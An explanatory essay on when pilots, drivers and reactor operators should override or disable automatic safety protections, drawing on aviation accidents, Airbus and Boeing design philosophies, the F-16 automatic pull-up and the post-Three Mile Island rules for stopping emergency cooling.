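# When operators should override automatic protections in an emergency

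## Automatic protections and ways to override them

An automatic protection is a function designed to prevent a specific danger. It acts, limits what the operator can do, or gives a warning, without anyone requesting it. Airliners have protections against stalling, reactors against loss of cooling, trains against passing a red signal, and trucks against hitting the vehicle ahead. The operator is the person at the controls, such as a pilot, a driver, or a crew member in a reactor control room. The operator and the protection usually don't conflict, but a protection can act when the danger is absent, usually because of bad sensor data. During such a false activation, the operator may have only seconds to decide whether to stop the protection or let it continue.

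### Sensor, threshold, action

In a protection that acts, a sensor takes a reading, a computer or relay compares it with a threshold, and a mechanism responds once the threshold is crossed. Electropedia's *protection system* (2014), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the reactor version similarly, as a system that monitors the reactor and automatically starts preventive action when it senses an abnormal condition.

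An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air, which is not the same as how steeply the nose points. Increasing this angle adds lift until it reaches a critical value, beyond which the smooth airflow over the wing breaks up and lift falls. This is called a stall. It does not involve the engines and, according to the training site The Wise Pilot, can happen at any airspeed. Pilots recover by reducing the angle of attack, which normally means lowering the nose and losing height. At high altitude the loss is several thousand feet, according to *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), guidance for airlines from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A stall warning comes before the stall, while the pilot can still prevent it. The warning may be natural, such as buffeting of the airframe, or artificial, such as the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the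 pilot's control column.

Some aircraft also have a stick pusher. Sensors on the outside of the aircraft measure the angle of attack. If the angle passes a threshold and the pilot has not responded to the shaker, the pusher forces the column forward and the nose drops, as Flying's *How it Works* explains.

An autopilot flies the aircraft along the height, heading or path that the crew has selected, whereas a protection stays idle until something crosses a threshold. Modern Airbus aircraft are "fly-by-wire", meaning that computers turn the pilot's inputs into electrical signals to the control surfaces, in place of a direct mechanical link. Airbus explains in its overview of flight protections that these computers process inputs from both the pilot and the autopilot, and that the protections are part of the computers' control laws. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot therefore still has the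 protections.

That pilot has made a handoff, a transfer of control between the automation and a person, in either direction. Handoffs carry their own risks. The FAA lists an unexpected change from automated to manual flight among the factors that lead to stalls. It also warns that if the autopilot disconnects during a stall, the nose can pitch up abruptly when the pilot needs it to go down.

In a pressurized water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. If a pipe breaks, water escapes, the pressure falls, and the fuel can overheat. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US nuclear regulator for one family of plants, describes the automatic protection against this. Three separate channels measure the pressure. When two of them fall to 1,807 pounds per square inch, roughly 120 times atmospheric pressure, the logic shuts the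 reactor down if it is still running and starts emergency cooling. In this process, called safety injection, pumps force in water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons and so helps to keep the chain reaction stopped. The manual also describes different pumps for different breaks. Some deliver a little water against high pressure for a small leak, while others deliver a lot at low pressure for a large one.

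The system uses a two-out-of-three vote because sensors fail. A single faulty channel can neither start the pumps by wrongly reading low nor keep them from starting by wrongly reading high. But if two channels fail in the same way, they outvote the one that still works. Another design that the NRC describes requires any two of four channels to agree.

### Protections that act, limit or warn

The stick pusher and emergency cooling take action themselves, while other protections only limit what the operator can do. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) describes how test pilots set two angles of attack for its stall protection: AlphaProt, the lower angle, where the protection engages, and AlphaMax, which the aircraft must not exceed. Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*, which draws on the manufacturer's training manual, explains that when an aircraft flies level with its engines at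 idle, it slows, its angle of attack rises, and the automatic trim stops at AlphaProt.

An operator cannot exceed a hard limit while the protection works, whereas a soft limit yields to extra force or a deliberate action. A pilot can rely on a hard limit in an emergency, but has to know whether the protection is still working. If the ground is suddenly too close, Airbus tells crews to pull the stick fully back "without any limitation" and let the protection keep the wing from stalling. If a stall warning sounds, however, the crew must begin stall recovery at once, because the aircraft may have dropped into a control mode without the protection.

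A third group of protections only warns the operator. It includes the stick shaker in aircraft and the lane departure warning in trucks.

The difference between a warning and an automatic action matters a good deal when the sensor is wrong. A false warning can do harm only through the operator, who may be distracted or respond to a danger that does not exist, but a false action moves the machine itself. The US Department of Transportation has published a proposed safety order about angle-of-attack probes that became blocked during a climb. The Airbus stall protection worked as designed, but it was responding to a false reading. This could cause a continuous nose-down movement that the pilot cannot stop even with the stick fully back.

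### Overriding and disabling

Overriding a protection means temporarily countering or exceeding its action while it stays switched on, whereas disabling it means switching it off so that it cannot act until someone restores it. For example, a truck driver who accelerates during automatic braking overrides the system, which remains ready to brake for the next obstacle. A driver who turned the system off before setting out would not have that protection.

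European law distinguishes overriding a protection from disabling it. The EU's rules for buses and trucks, published on EUR-Lex, require that drivers be able to override the emergency braking and lane-warning systems. Disabling them is harder, because the driver must switch off each system separately through a sequence of actions, and the systems come back on every time the vehicle starts. Noise is the most common reason drivers want to turn off a warning, and the rules let them easily mute the sound without losing any other function.

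Operators can disable a protection reversibly or irreversibly. Cutting a sensor's wire is irreversible in practice. Disabling a protection is also effectively irreversible if restoring it takes longer than the emergency lasts, for example ten minutes in a two-minute emergency.

With reversible methods, it matters a lot what restores the protection. During a planned cooldown, reactor operators must lower the pressure below the point where emergency cooling would start. The design in the NRC manual lets them block the automatic start once the pressure is below 1,915 pounds per square inch. If the pressure rises above that level again, the block lifts automatically, so nobody has to remember to remove it.

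After a real start, however, operators at the same plant cannot cancel the signal for about 60 seconds. The designers wanted to keep people from interrupting a valid start, and some of the valves and pumps need several seconds to line up. After that, the operators may press reset. This has no visible effect, because the pumps keep running until somebody stops them, but it blocks every further automatic start. This time the protection does not come back by itself. The operators must either start the system by hand or close the breakers that shut the reactor down.

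Disabling a protection can also remove functions the operator wanted to keep. Airbus' *Overspeed event with crew take-over and OEB49 application* describes a procedure for a false stall protection in which the crew switches off two of the three units that supply air data. The aircraft then reverts to a simpler control mode. It loses the faulty protection, but also the working protections against excessive bank and pitch, the autopilot and the automatic control of thrust. The crew can switch the units on again, but has to do more of the flying until then.

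### Two ways to be wrong

Put the state of the protection beside the operator's choice and there are four outcomes.

| | Operator leaves it on | Operator switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| **Protection is right** (working properly) | The protection can meet the danger | **Unjustified disabling** |
| **Protection is wrong** (false activation causing harm) | **Missed override** | The harm from the false activation stops |

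Unjustified disabling means switching off a protection that was working properly and might be needed. It is an error even if the danger never arrives and nobody is hurt. A missed override means letting a protection's false activation cause harm when the operator could have countered the protection or switched it off.

The case against disabling stall protection is easy to see. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* names loss of control in flight as the leading cause of fatal accidents in commercial aviation worldwide. Airbus says such accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with these protections. That is a manufacturer's figure, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, so the protections cannot explain the whole fall. The FAA says only that protected aircraft have had fewer stalls, and that the stalls that do occur typically follow a failure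 of the protection. A crew that disables a working protection puts the aircraft into that same more dangerous mode.

The harm from failing to override a false activation varies widely. A false nose-down command can destroy an aircraft, while an unneeded safety injection at a nuclear plant mostly costs money, at least at first. The cold water stresses the metal of the injection nozzles, and the plant must remove the boron before it restarts. The NRC's *Issue 8*, a review of unneeded injections, treats the metal fatigue as an economic matter. Its safety concern is that operators may get into the habit of stopping injections. They usually ended unneeded ones within one to eight minutes, after checking other instruments, and a crew that has done this many times may one day stop an injection that the core needs. *Issue 8* acknowledges that this effect is hard to quantify. If the effect is real,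 false activations cause harm both directly and by training people to override protections they need.

A rule that reduces missed overrides tends to increase unjustified ones, and vice versa, because operators have to rely on signs that can appear in both false and genuine activations. In an invented example, a protection activates 10,000 times across a fleet, and 10 of those activations are false. A certain sign appears in 9 of the 10 false activations and in 1% of the genuine ones. If crews disable the protection whenever they see the sign, they miss one false activation and wrongly disable the protection about 100 times. If the rule also requires a second sign, and the two appear together in 5 of the false activations and 0.1% of the genuine ones, unjustified overrides fall to about 10, but missed overrides rise from 1 to 5. Even under the stricter rule, unjustified overrides outnumber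 justified ones by two to one because genuine activations are so common.

How sure an operator should be before disabling a protection depends on the harm each error would cause. Let *p* be the chance that the activation is false, *U* the expected harm from disabling a protection that activated correctly, and *M* the expected harm from leaving a falsely activated one on. If the correct choices cause no harm, disabling is better when *p* is greater than *U*/(*U* + *M*). This threshold is 50% when the harms are equal, 10% when a missed override is nine times as bad as an unjustified one, and 90% when the reverse is true. Operators don't work this out during an emergency, so whoever writes the rule has to do it beforehand. Reducing both errors together requires better evidence, such as a sensor that fails less often or a sign that more clearly distinguishes false activations from correct ones.

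### Entry conditions and the competing views

Rules for overriding a protection usually take the form of a procedure with an entry condition, which is the observable state that must hold before the operator may apply the procedure. Airbus's procedure for false activation of stall protection calls for immediate action when the nose keeps going down, full backward stick cannot stop it, and the aircraft is flying above the lowest speed that the crew may normally select. This condition is outcome-based because it describes what the aircraft is doing, whereas a cause-based condition would require the pilot to work out which part has failed.

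A narrow rule lets operators disable a protection only when a few stated conditions hold. An aircraft's falling nose is not enough by itself, nor is a suspicious instrument combined with a bad feeling. By contrast, the NRC review found that plants had written criteria for ending a safety injection but apparently no specific criteria for telling an unneeded start from a real one, so operators had to rely on judgment and experience.

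There are four main views on who or what should decide whether to override an automatic protection. The first is that the operator should decide, since a person on the spot may see something the designers didn't foresee. The second is that the protection should stay on, because real dangers outnumber false activations and people in an emergency are poor judges of which one they face. The third is that operators should be able to override or disable a protection, but only under conditions specified in advance. The fourth is that machines should detect their own faults, so that the decision isn't left to the operator. Airbus's "watchdog" function, for example, disables the stall protection when the aircraft's actual behavior does not fit the activation.

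## Should the operator or the protection have the last word?

The limits on a Boeing 777 are soft, meaning the pilot can override them, while those on an Airbus are hard, meaning the pilot cannot. Both companies wanted to prevent the same accidents, but they disagreed about who should have the last word on the rare flight when the limit itself is the problem.

### Boeing's soft limits and Airbus's hard ones

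Boeing 777 pilots can override the aircraft's automatic protections or disable them. When a pilot rolls past a preset bank angle, a motor pushes back on the control wheel, but a pilot who pushes harder keeps rolling. Near the aircraft's other limits, warnings appear and the controls get heavier, but the pilot can continue, according to Aviation Today (1999). Boeing also fitted a guarded switch above the pilots' heads that shuts off the main flight computers, according to *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the US pilots' union. Airbus offered no comparable switch.

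Engines can have soft limits too. McDonnell Douglas put a bar across the throttle travel of its MD-90. In normal use the engines gave 25,000 or 28,000 pounds of thrust each, depending on the airline's order. A pilot about to hit the ground could push the throttles through the bar and get more than 30,000.

The hard limits on an Airbus cover angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. The computers allow no more than 2.5 g, although the structure has a 50% safety margin and should hold to about 3.75 g. Much of the argument about hard limits concerns that margin.

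The choice was partly practical. Rogers mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan suggesting that rising resistance works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance. Airbus pilots fly with a small sidestick, so Airbus may have had little choice. The US industry has not settled on one type of limit. SKYbrary's *SE040*, a safety recommendation for new aircraft, calls for protection against low speed and excessive bank "using hard or soft limits".

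### The case for the operator

Charles Billings, a former flight surgeon who worked at NASA, gives the fullest statement of the first view in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He assumes that the pilot will remain ultimately responsible for safety, and concludes that the pilot must be in command and therefore must be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation. Monitoring requires the automation to be predictable, because a pilot can't spot abnormal behavior without knowing what is normal.

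One argument for giving operators the last word is that designers cannot foresee every case. Billings credits people with the ability to "cope with failures not envisioned by aircraft and aviation system designers". The crew of a United Airlines DC-10 did this near Sioux City in 1989, after debris from a failed engine cut all the hydraulic lines. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and most of the people aboard survived. The accident is good evidence for keeping a pilot in the cockpit but weaker evidence for an override, because no automatic protection was blocking the crew's actions.

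Rogers has examples that fit better. In 1993 an A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway and aquaplaned. Its computers allowed reverse thrust and the other braking devices only once both main wheels carried enough weight, and for several seconds they didn't. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The designers of an early version of the F-16 fighter set hard limits without predicting a type of deep stall that pilots later met in flight. The flight computer blocked the control movements needed to recover, so the pilot could only eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override.

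Rogers argues that a designer who forbids overriding may only replace the pilot's errors with the designer's own. But restoring the override makes the pilot's errors possible again. The Warsaw logic existed because reverse thrust in the air can destroy an aircraft, as it did to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991 when a reverser deployed during the climb after a malfunction. A manual override would have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have let every other crew deploy the reversers too early. The Polish investigators recommended studying an emergency override. Airbus instead changed the logic so that weight on one wheel partly extends the speed brakes, which press the aircraft onto the runway.

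The other premise is about responsibility. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker, who worked for Billings as a research assistant, quotes Billings as telling air traffic specialists that "you cannot hold someone responsible for something over which they don't have full authority". Dekker adds that limiting people's authority, especially without telling them, shows a lack of trust in them as professionals.

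The principle that authority should match responsibility is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the operator or the protection should have the last word. A manufacturer that sets a hard limit could match the two by accepting the blame for what happens at that limit. Passengers care more about which arrangement kills fewer people.

US law supports the operator's authority, though less completely than the union's case suggests. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the captain the final authority on operating the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may break any general flight rule as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the regulator asks.

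Reactor crews have a narrower power. The NRC lets a plant depart from its license in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the license is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure first. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that this is the lowest rank that may approve it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* extends much the same power to plants licensed under a newer set of reactor rules.

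These rules give permission, but they don't guarantee the physical means to act on it. A captain may be legally free to pull 3 g to avoid a mountain, but an A320 with its protections working will still limit the maneuver to 2.5 g.

The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970) comes closer to requiring a means of override. This design rule for airliners covers automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the standards for how it flies. If such a system fails, the pilot must be able to counter the failure initially without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching off the system or its failed part, or by moving the controls in the normal direction. Rogers gives an example of what the rule guards against. On some older aircraft without an off switch, crews had to hold the column back by force against a faulty stick pusher. The rule also requires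 a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot didn't know about it. But it applies to failures, and doesn't give pilots the right to override a protection that is working.

Billings, too, accepts some restrictions on overrides. The guideline is to let pilots exceed normal limits unless there are "truly compelling reasons" against it. Billings also wanted automation to question some commands before carrying them out, such as closing the fuel valves on both engines in flight, which crews had done at least twice.

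### What the extra g is worth

The strongest practical argument for exceeding a limit concerns an aircraft diving toward the ground. If the aircraft pulls out along a circular path at constant speed, the circle's radius is roughly *v*²/(*g*(*n* − 1)), where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration of gravity and *n* the load factor. Raising the load factor from 2.5 to 3.75 shrinks the radius by 45%. Leveling off from a 30-degree dive at 200 meters per second then takes about 650 feet of altitude instead of 1,200. If the ground is 900 feet below, an undamaged aircraft held to a hard limit of 2.5 will hit it.

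Rogers therefore wants the pilot to have the choice between hitting the ground and possibly overstressing the aircraft. But the pilot would be guessing at the risk of overstress, because airliners usually have no instrument that shows load factor, and the 777 of the time gave no specific warning at 2.5 g. The true limit is also uncertain. By simple arithmetic, an A320 that has burned off fuel could carry 4.9 g with the same total load on its structure, but Rogers concedes that no engineering analysis supported that figure.

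Both Billings and Rogers cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power on one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985, rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet. The crew recovered it at around 5 g, with damage to the tail. Rogers lists the flight among cases where a crew "needed or used" more than 2.5 g. The recovery proves that an airliner can survive well beyond its design limit, but not that the crew needed to pull that hard. Billings, however, cites the flight because the crew had missed several visible signs that the autopilot was running out of control authority. A hard bank limit might have stopped the roll before anyone needed 5 g.

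### The case for the protection

The opposing view also has two premises. The first is that a working protection is right far more often than a person in a hurry. Reactor designers have taken this furthest. German nuclear standards require the automatic systems to handle the accidents a plant is designed for during the first 30 minutes without any operator action. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety doesn't depend on it. Hundreds of alarms go off early in an accident, and a crew needs time to work out what has happened. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling that the core needed.

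The nuclear rule works because a reactor can usually tolerate half an hour of unnecessary cooling. Even half a minute of unnecessary nose-down commands is too much for an aircraft. The rule therefore supports giving crews time to think when a protection's mistakes do little harm, but it offers little guidance on protections whose mistakes are dangerous.

The second premise is that a pilot can safely use the controls to their full extent only if an automatic limit keeps the aircraft within safe bounds. To escape terrain after a warning, the pilot of a conventional airliner applies full thrust and raises the nose at about 3 degrees per second, slowly enough to avoid a stall or an overload. The pilot then holds the nose at 15 to 20 degrees. If the stick shaker goes off, the pilot has to fly right at the point where it activates while speed and control forces keep changing. An Airbus pilot instead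 uses the full pull described earlier, because Airbus makes the protection robust enough for the pilot to "stand on" it.

Whether the pilot or the protection has the last word can affect the outcome. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia. According to Rogers, the accident report calculated that a perfectly flown pull-up could have put the aircraft 300 feet above the point where it first struck. Hardly any pilot flies perfectly at the edge of a stall warning. Rogers argues for overrides but names Cali as an accident where fly-by-wire might have made a difference.

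The union's pilots tested this in flight, performing simulated terrain escapes in an Airbus A330 in Toulouse and a Boeing 777 in Seattle. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when the pilots made set control inputs, but when they flew toward a target, they got more consistent results in the A330 and reached the target sooner. Full back stick also worked better than the slower conventional pull, with no added risk of exceeding the limits, and required no special training.

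The test team still preferred the 777's soft limits, even though the hard limits did better at the task it measured. Rogers calls this preference a subjective judgment, based on the possibility of situations that the designers hadn't foreseen. A planned flight test can't measure those, so the preference doesn't contradict the result. Pilots also have to pull the stick fully back to benefit from the hard limits, but the team found that no US airline was following this Airbus procedure, because none thought it prudent.

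European regulators once applied the second view to the automatic go-around, in which the autopilot abandons a landing and climbs away. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, they regarded it as an emergency measure that pilots should not tamper with. Pilots could stop it by deliberately disconnecting the autopilot, but not by pushing on the controls. On aircraft that it certified first, the FAA allowed autopilots that disconnected when the pilot pushed. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of a China Airlines A300 accidentally triggered the go-around and pushed the control column forward to continue the landing. The autopilot moved the tail's horizontal stabilizer to raise the nose, and the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Learmount judges that the accident probably would not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the crew pushed. The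 Europeans dropped their requirement in March 1996.

The Nagoya crew always had a way to disable the automation, but the movement a pilot makes instinctively did not override it.

### Two hard cases

Qantas Flight 72 is the most difficult case for defenders of hard limits. On October 7, 2008, an A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send short spikes of false readings, some showing a very high angle of attack. The flight computers were designed to filter out a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But a second spike could get through if it arrived just as that period ended, and one did. The computers reacted to a stall that wasn't happening and pushed the nose down.

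The captain pulled back on the stick, and at first nothing happened. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and people who weren't wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again and lost another 400 feet. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, with more than 110 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

This strongly supports the premise about designers. They had foreseen false spikes and written a filter for them, but had missed one pattern. Airbus says its normal protections remain available after any single failure. On this flight that was the problem, because the protections remained available after one unit failed and acted on that unit's data.

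It is less clear that an override would have spared the passengers. The first drop lasted only a few seconds, and much of that time had passed before the captain could react. A soft limit might have made the drop smaller. A switch to disable the protection could have prevented the second drop, but only if the crew had worked out the cause in under three minutes while dealing with a stream of false stall and overspeed warnings. The Australian investigators knew of no other pitch-down caused by this flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and Airbus has since rewritten the filter.

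US Airways Flight 1549 is the harder case for those who want an override. On January 15, 2009, an A320 hit a flock of geese after taking off from New York and lost almost all thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger glided it to the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. Near the end, the aircraft was flying slowly enough to activate its stall protection. In the last seconds, Sullenberger could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, which no one could have recovered from at that height.

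But the US investigators found that the protection software had also softened Sullenberger's inputs in the last 50 feet, so the nose rose less than it could have. The angle of attack at touchdown was 13 to 14 degrees, below the limit of 17.5. The aircraft hit the water while descending at 12.5 feet per second, much faster than the 3.5 the manufacturer had assumed when certifying it for ditching, and the rear fuselage broke open.

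Ten years earlier, Rogers had warned about performance that was "available but not attainable", and in this case the protection withheld about 3.5 degrees of it. With an override, a pilot might have used those degrees to land more softly, but would have had to judge the edge of a stall by feel, over water, with no thrust and no second attempt. Most pilots would probably do better with the protection. The investigators wanted airlines to teach pilots that the protection can reduce the aircraft's response to their inputs, but did not ask for an override.

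### The F-16's automatic pull-up

A designer can also let a protection take control but give the pilot the power to stop it. In an early proposal for the very large airliner that became the A380, Airbus considered an automatic climb after a terrain warning, with no pilot override. Rogers objected in the paper that letting a machine do this on a possibly false warning, without an override, would be "unconscionable". Aircraft circling at high altitude while waiting to land had received false terrain warnings because the radar altimeter had locked onto another aircraft below, and a sudden climb there could be catastrophic.

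In 2014, the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an automatic pull-up that the pilot can override, on its F-16s. The system constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery immediately and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

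The designers required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions with the ground. This ranking determines what the system does in doubtful cases. Starting a recovery earlier would save a few more aircraft, but it would also interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose. The designers therefore made the system wait until a pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. They accepted that it would fail to prevent some collisions in return for few false activations. A pilot who still disagrees with a recovery can stop it with a switch on the stick.

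By the early 2020s the system had saved at least ten pilots. One was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona in 2016 and could not have responded to any warning. The first view, that the operator should have the last word, doesn't cover this case because the pilot couldn't make a decision. The override does no harm in such cases, since an unconscious pilot can't use it to stop the system.

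This would be harder to copy in an airliner. A fighter rolls quickly and pulls 5 g, so its computer can wait until almost the last moment to act. An airliner is limited to 2.5 g, so its computer would have to act much sooner, when an alert pilot may still have a good reason to hold the present path. The system would then interrupt more pilots who had the situation under control, giving them more reason to use the switch.

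### Telling a false activation from a true one

In 1999, Rogers proposed a similar compromise for airliners, with hard limits that a pilot can reach at once by pulling fully back and a switch that removes them. The switch would resolve most of the dispute about authority, but it would still be unclear whether pilots would press it on a flight like Qantas 72 and not on one like US Airways 1549.

Billings thought people were excellent at detecting signals in noise and could reason well under uncertainty. This view is still current among designers. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes "defer to people" among its fourteen rules for machines that work alongside humans. But Billings also reports that early ground-proximity warning systems gave so many false alarms that crews came to distrust them. The crews had full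 authority to dismiss the warnings, and they ignored real ones, with tragic results.

Better protections create the opposite problem. Billings advises designers to assume "that pilots will rely on reliable automation, because they will". A pilot who has not seen a false activation in 20 years will be slow to suspect one and will have had no practice recognizing it.

In the invented fleet from the previous section, 10 of the 10,000 activations were false, so before the crew looks at any evidence, the odds are 999 to 1 that an activation is genuine. If wrongly disabling the protection is as harmful as missing a needed override, disabling makes sense only on signs that are at least 999 times as likely in a false activation as in a genuine one. If a missed override is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 111. The single sign in that example was 90 times as likely, just short of even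 the lower threshold. The pair of signs was 500 times as likely, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

Those who would give the operator the last word must believe that crews can find evidence strong enough to justify an override within seconds, while frightened and with alarms sounding. Having an override switch doesn't give crews that evidence, as the two fatal 737 MAX accidents show. Those who favor the protection must believe that crews mostly can't find it in time, or that false activations are too rare to justify letting them try.

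## Written conditions for override: nuclear cooling after Three Mile Island

The third view is that operators should override automatic protections only under written conditions. The operator still acts, but engineers have already worked out when an override is justified, using calculations and without the pressure of an emergency. US reactor crews have worked this way with emergency cooling since 1979. In response to the accident at Three Mile Island (TMI) that spring, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote the conditions in a hurry and soon had to correct them.

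### The gauge that misled the crew

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The steam generators could no longer carry enough heat away from the reactor's water, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to relieve the pressure, and within seconds the reactor shut down automatically. Radioactive decay in the fuel still produced about 6% of the earlier heat. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the valve was no longer receiving the power that opened it, but the crew assumed the valve was shut. It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

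Two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started two high-pressure injection pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. This was the right response to a leak. But no instrument in the control room showed how much water the reactor held, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the reactor's piping that normally holds water under a cushion of steam. The stuck valve was on top of this tank. Water rose through the tank on its way out, and steam forming in the reactor pushed more water into it, so the level gauge went up while the reactor was losing water.

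The utility and the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had taught operators not to let the pressurizer "go solid", or fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, recounts that the shift foreman saw the level rising and, about four and a half minutes into the accident, ordered one pump shut off and the other sharply throttled. This left a flow of less than 100 gallons a minute. An operator, Edward Frederick, later testified that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive". About half the core melted. The President's Commission concluded that if the crew had left the pumps on, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience for the utility.

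The crew was not justified in disabling the automatic protection, because they had evidence against the gauge. The pressure kept falling after injection began, which shouldn't happen in a closed system that is filling up. But they trusted the reading their training had taught them to watch.

In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, and operators there also stopped injection because the pressurizer looked full. The reactor was at very low power, but in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Babcock & Wilcox engineer Dunn (1978) warned the company's licensing manager that the same mistake at full power could well have uncovered the core. Dunn proposed letting operators stop injection only if the low-pressure pumps had spent 10 minutes delivering more water than the high-pressure pumps could, or if the pressure had returned to normal and the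 water leaving the reactor was no hotter than usual. Neither condition was met at TMI when the foreman gave the order 13 months later, but Babcock & Wilcox had not passed the rule on to its customers.

### Four wordings in three weeks

The NRC had already addressed overrides as an engineering problem in *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978), a circular issued three months before the accident. It described operators who had overridden a signal to ventilate the reactor building and, because of a flaw in the circuits, had unintentionally disabled the automatic closing of the ventilation valves. At TMI the operators had overridden the protection intentionally, and the regulator now had to say when that was acceptable.

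The NRC's first answer, *IE Bulletin No. 79-05* (1979), came four days after the accident and required owners to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety actions "without sufficient cause". This rule wouldn't have stopped the TMI crew, because they believed they had sufficient cause.

On April 5 the NRC dropped the exception. Its *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which applied to all operating Babcock & Wilcox reactors, prohibited operators from overriding the automatic actions of emergency systems. Taken literally, this contradicted the bulletin's next item, which set out when operators could stop the injection pumps.

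Owners of pressurized water reactors from other suppliers received a less strict version on April 11. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06* (1979) prohibited overrides "without careful review of plant conditions". This required operators to be careful but did not specify the reactor conditions that would permit an override, so a crew could review everything carefully and still be wrong.

The wording that lasted appeared on April 14. It allowed operators to override an automatic safety action only if continuing the action would "result in unsafe plant conditions". The NRC used it in *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) for Westinghouse reactors, *IE Bulletin No. 79-06B* (1979) for Combustion Engineering reactors, and *Bulletin 79-08* (1979) for boiling-water reactors, in which the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) extended the same exception to Babcock & Wilcox plants on April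 21. For the week in between, the flat ban applied only to these plants, the type that had just had the accident.

The regulator's example of an unsafe condition was a threat to the reactor vessel. Injection sends cold water against thick, hot steel. The inner surface shrinks and comes under tension while high pressure stretches the whole wall, so an existing flaw can grow into a crack. If the vessel breaks, no pump can keep the core covered. But the phrase "unsafe plant conditions" is nearly as open to interpretation as "sufficient cause", since the crew at TMI also thought a solid pressurizer was unsafe.

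Two other parts of the April bulletins did more to prevent a repeat. The first was an instruction to operators not to base decisions on a single reading when another could confirm it, and the second was a numerical rule for stopping injection. Owners of boiling-water reactors received the instruction about readings but no such rule, so the vague exception was their only written condition for override.

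It was also unclear who should write these conditions. When NRC staff went through the list with Combustion Engineering, the company declined to comment on the item about overrides because it considered that its customers' responsibility. Suppliers wrote guidelines and utilities turned them into procedures, and Dunn's proposal had stalled between supplier and utility.

### The termination rule, clause by clause

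Under the April 5 bulletin, once low pressure had automatically started the high-pressure pumps, the crew had to keep them running until either of two sets of conditions was met.

One set of conditions covered large leaks. Both low-pressure pumps had to be running, each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and conditions had to have been stable for 20 minutes. These pumps may run without delivering any water while the reactor's pressure is still high, so the rule specified a flow rather than relying on a light showing that the pumps were on. Requiring both pumps left one in reserve if the other failed, and the 20-minute wait reduced the risk of mistaking a brief lull for stability. In the Westinghouse version, NRC staff replaced the 1,000-gallon figure with a flow that "would assure stable plant behavior", which returned part of the judgment to the crew.

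The other set covered small leaks like the one at TMI. High-pressure injection had to have run for 20 minutes, and the water in all the hot and cold legs had to be at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure. The hot legs are the pipes that carry water from the reactor to the steam generators, and the cold legs bring it back. Checking all the legs is important because their temperatures can differ widely. Nearly two hours into the accident at TMI, cold injection water had brought the cold leg down to 150°F while the hot leg was climbing past 620°F. A crew that checked only the cold leg would have found water far below its boiling point while the core was overheating.

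If the crew stopped the pumps and could not keep the 50°F margin, they had to start them again. The crew could therefore correct a mistaken shutdown, provided someone kept watching the margin. The clause was needed because resetting the signal can block any further automatic start, as at the Westinghouse plant described earlier.

The chronology that the NRC attached to the bulletin gives enough data to apply the rule to the accident. Between 20 and 60 minutes in, the pressure held at about 1,015 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, and the water was at about 550°F. At that pressure, which is about 1,030 in absolute terms, standard steam tables put the boiling point at about 548°F. Under the rule, every leg would have had to be at 498°F or below before the crew could stop injection. The water was about 50 degrees too hot and was boiling. To regain the margin, the crew could have cooled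 the water by about 50 degrees or raised the pressure to about 1,530 pounds per square inch, where water boils at 600°F.

The foreman wouldn't have needed steam tables, because the rule required the pumps to run for 20 minutes and they had been running for only about two and a half when the order came.

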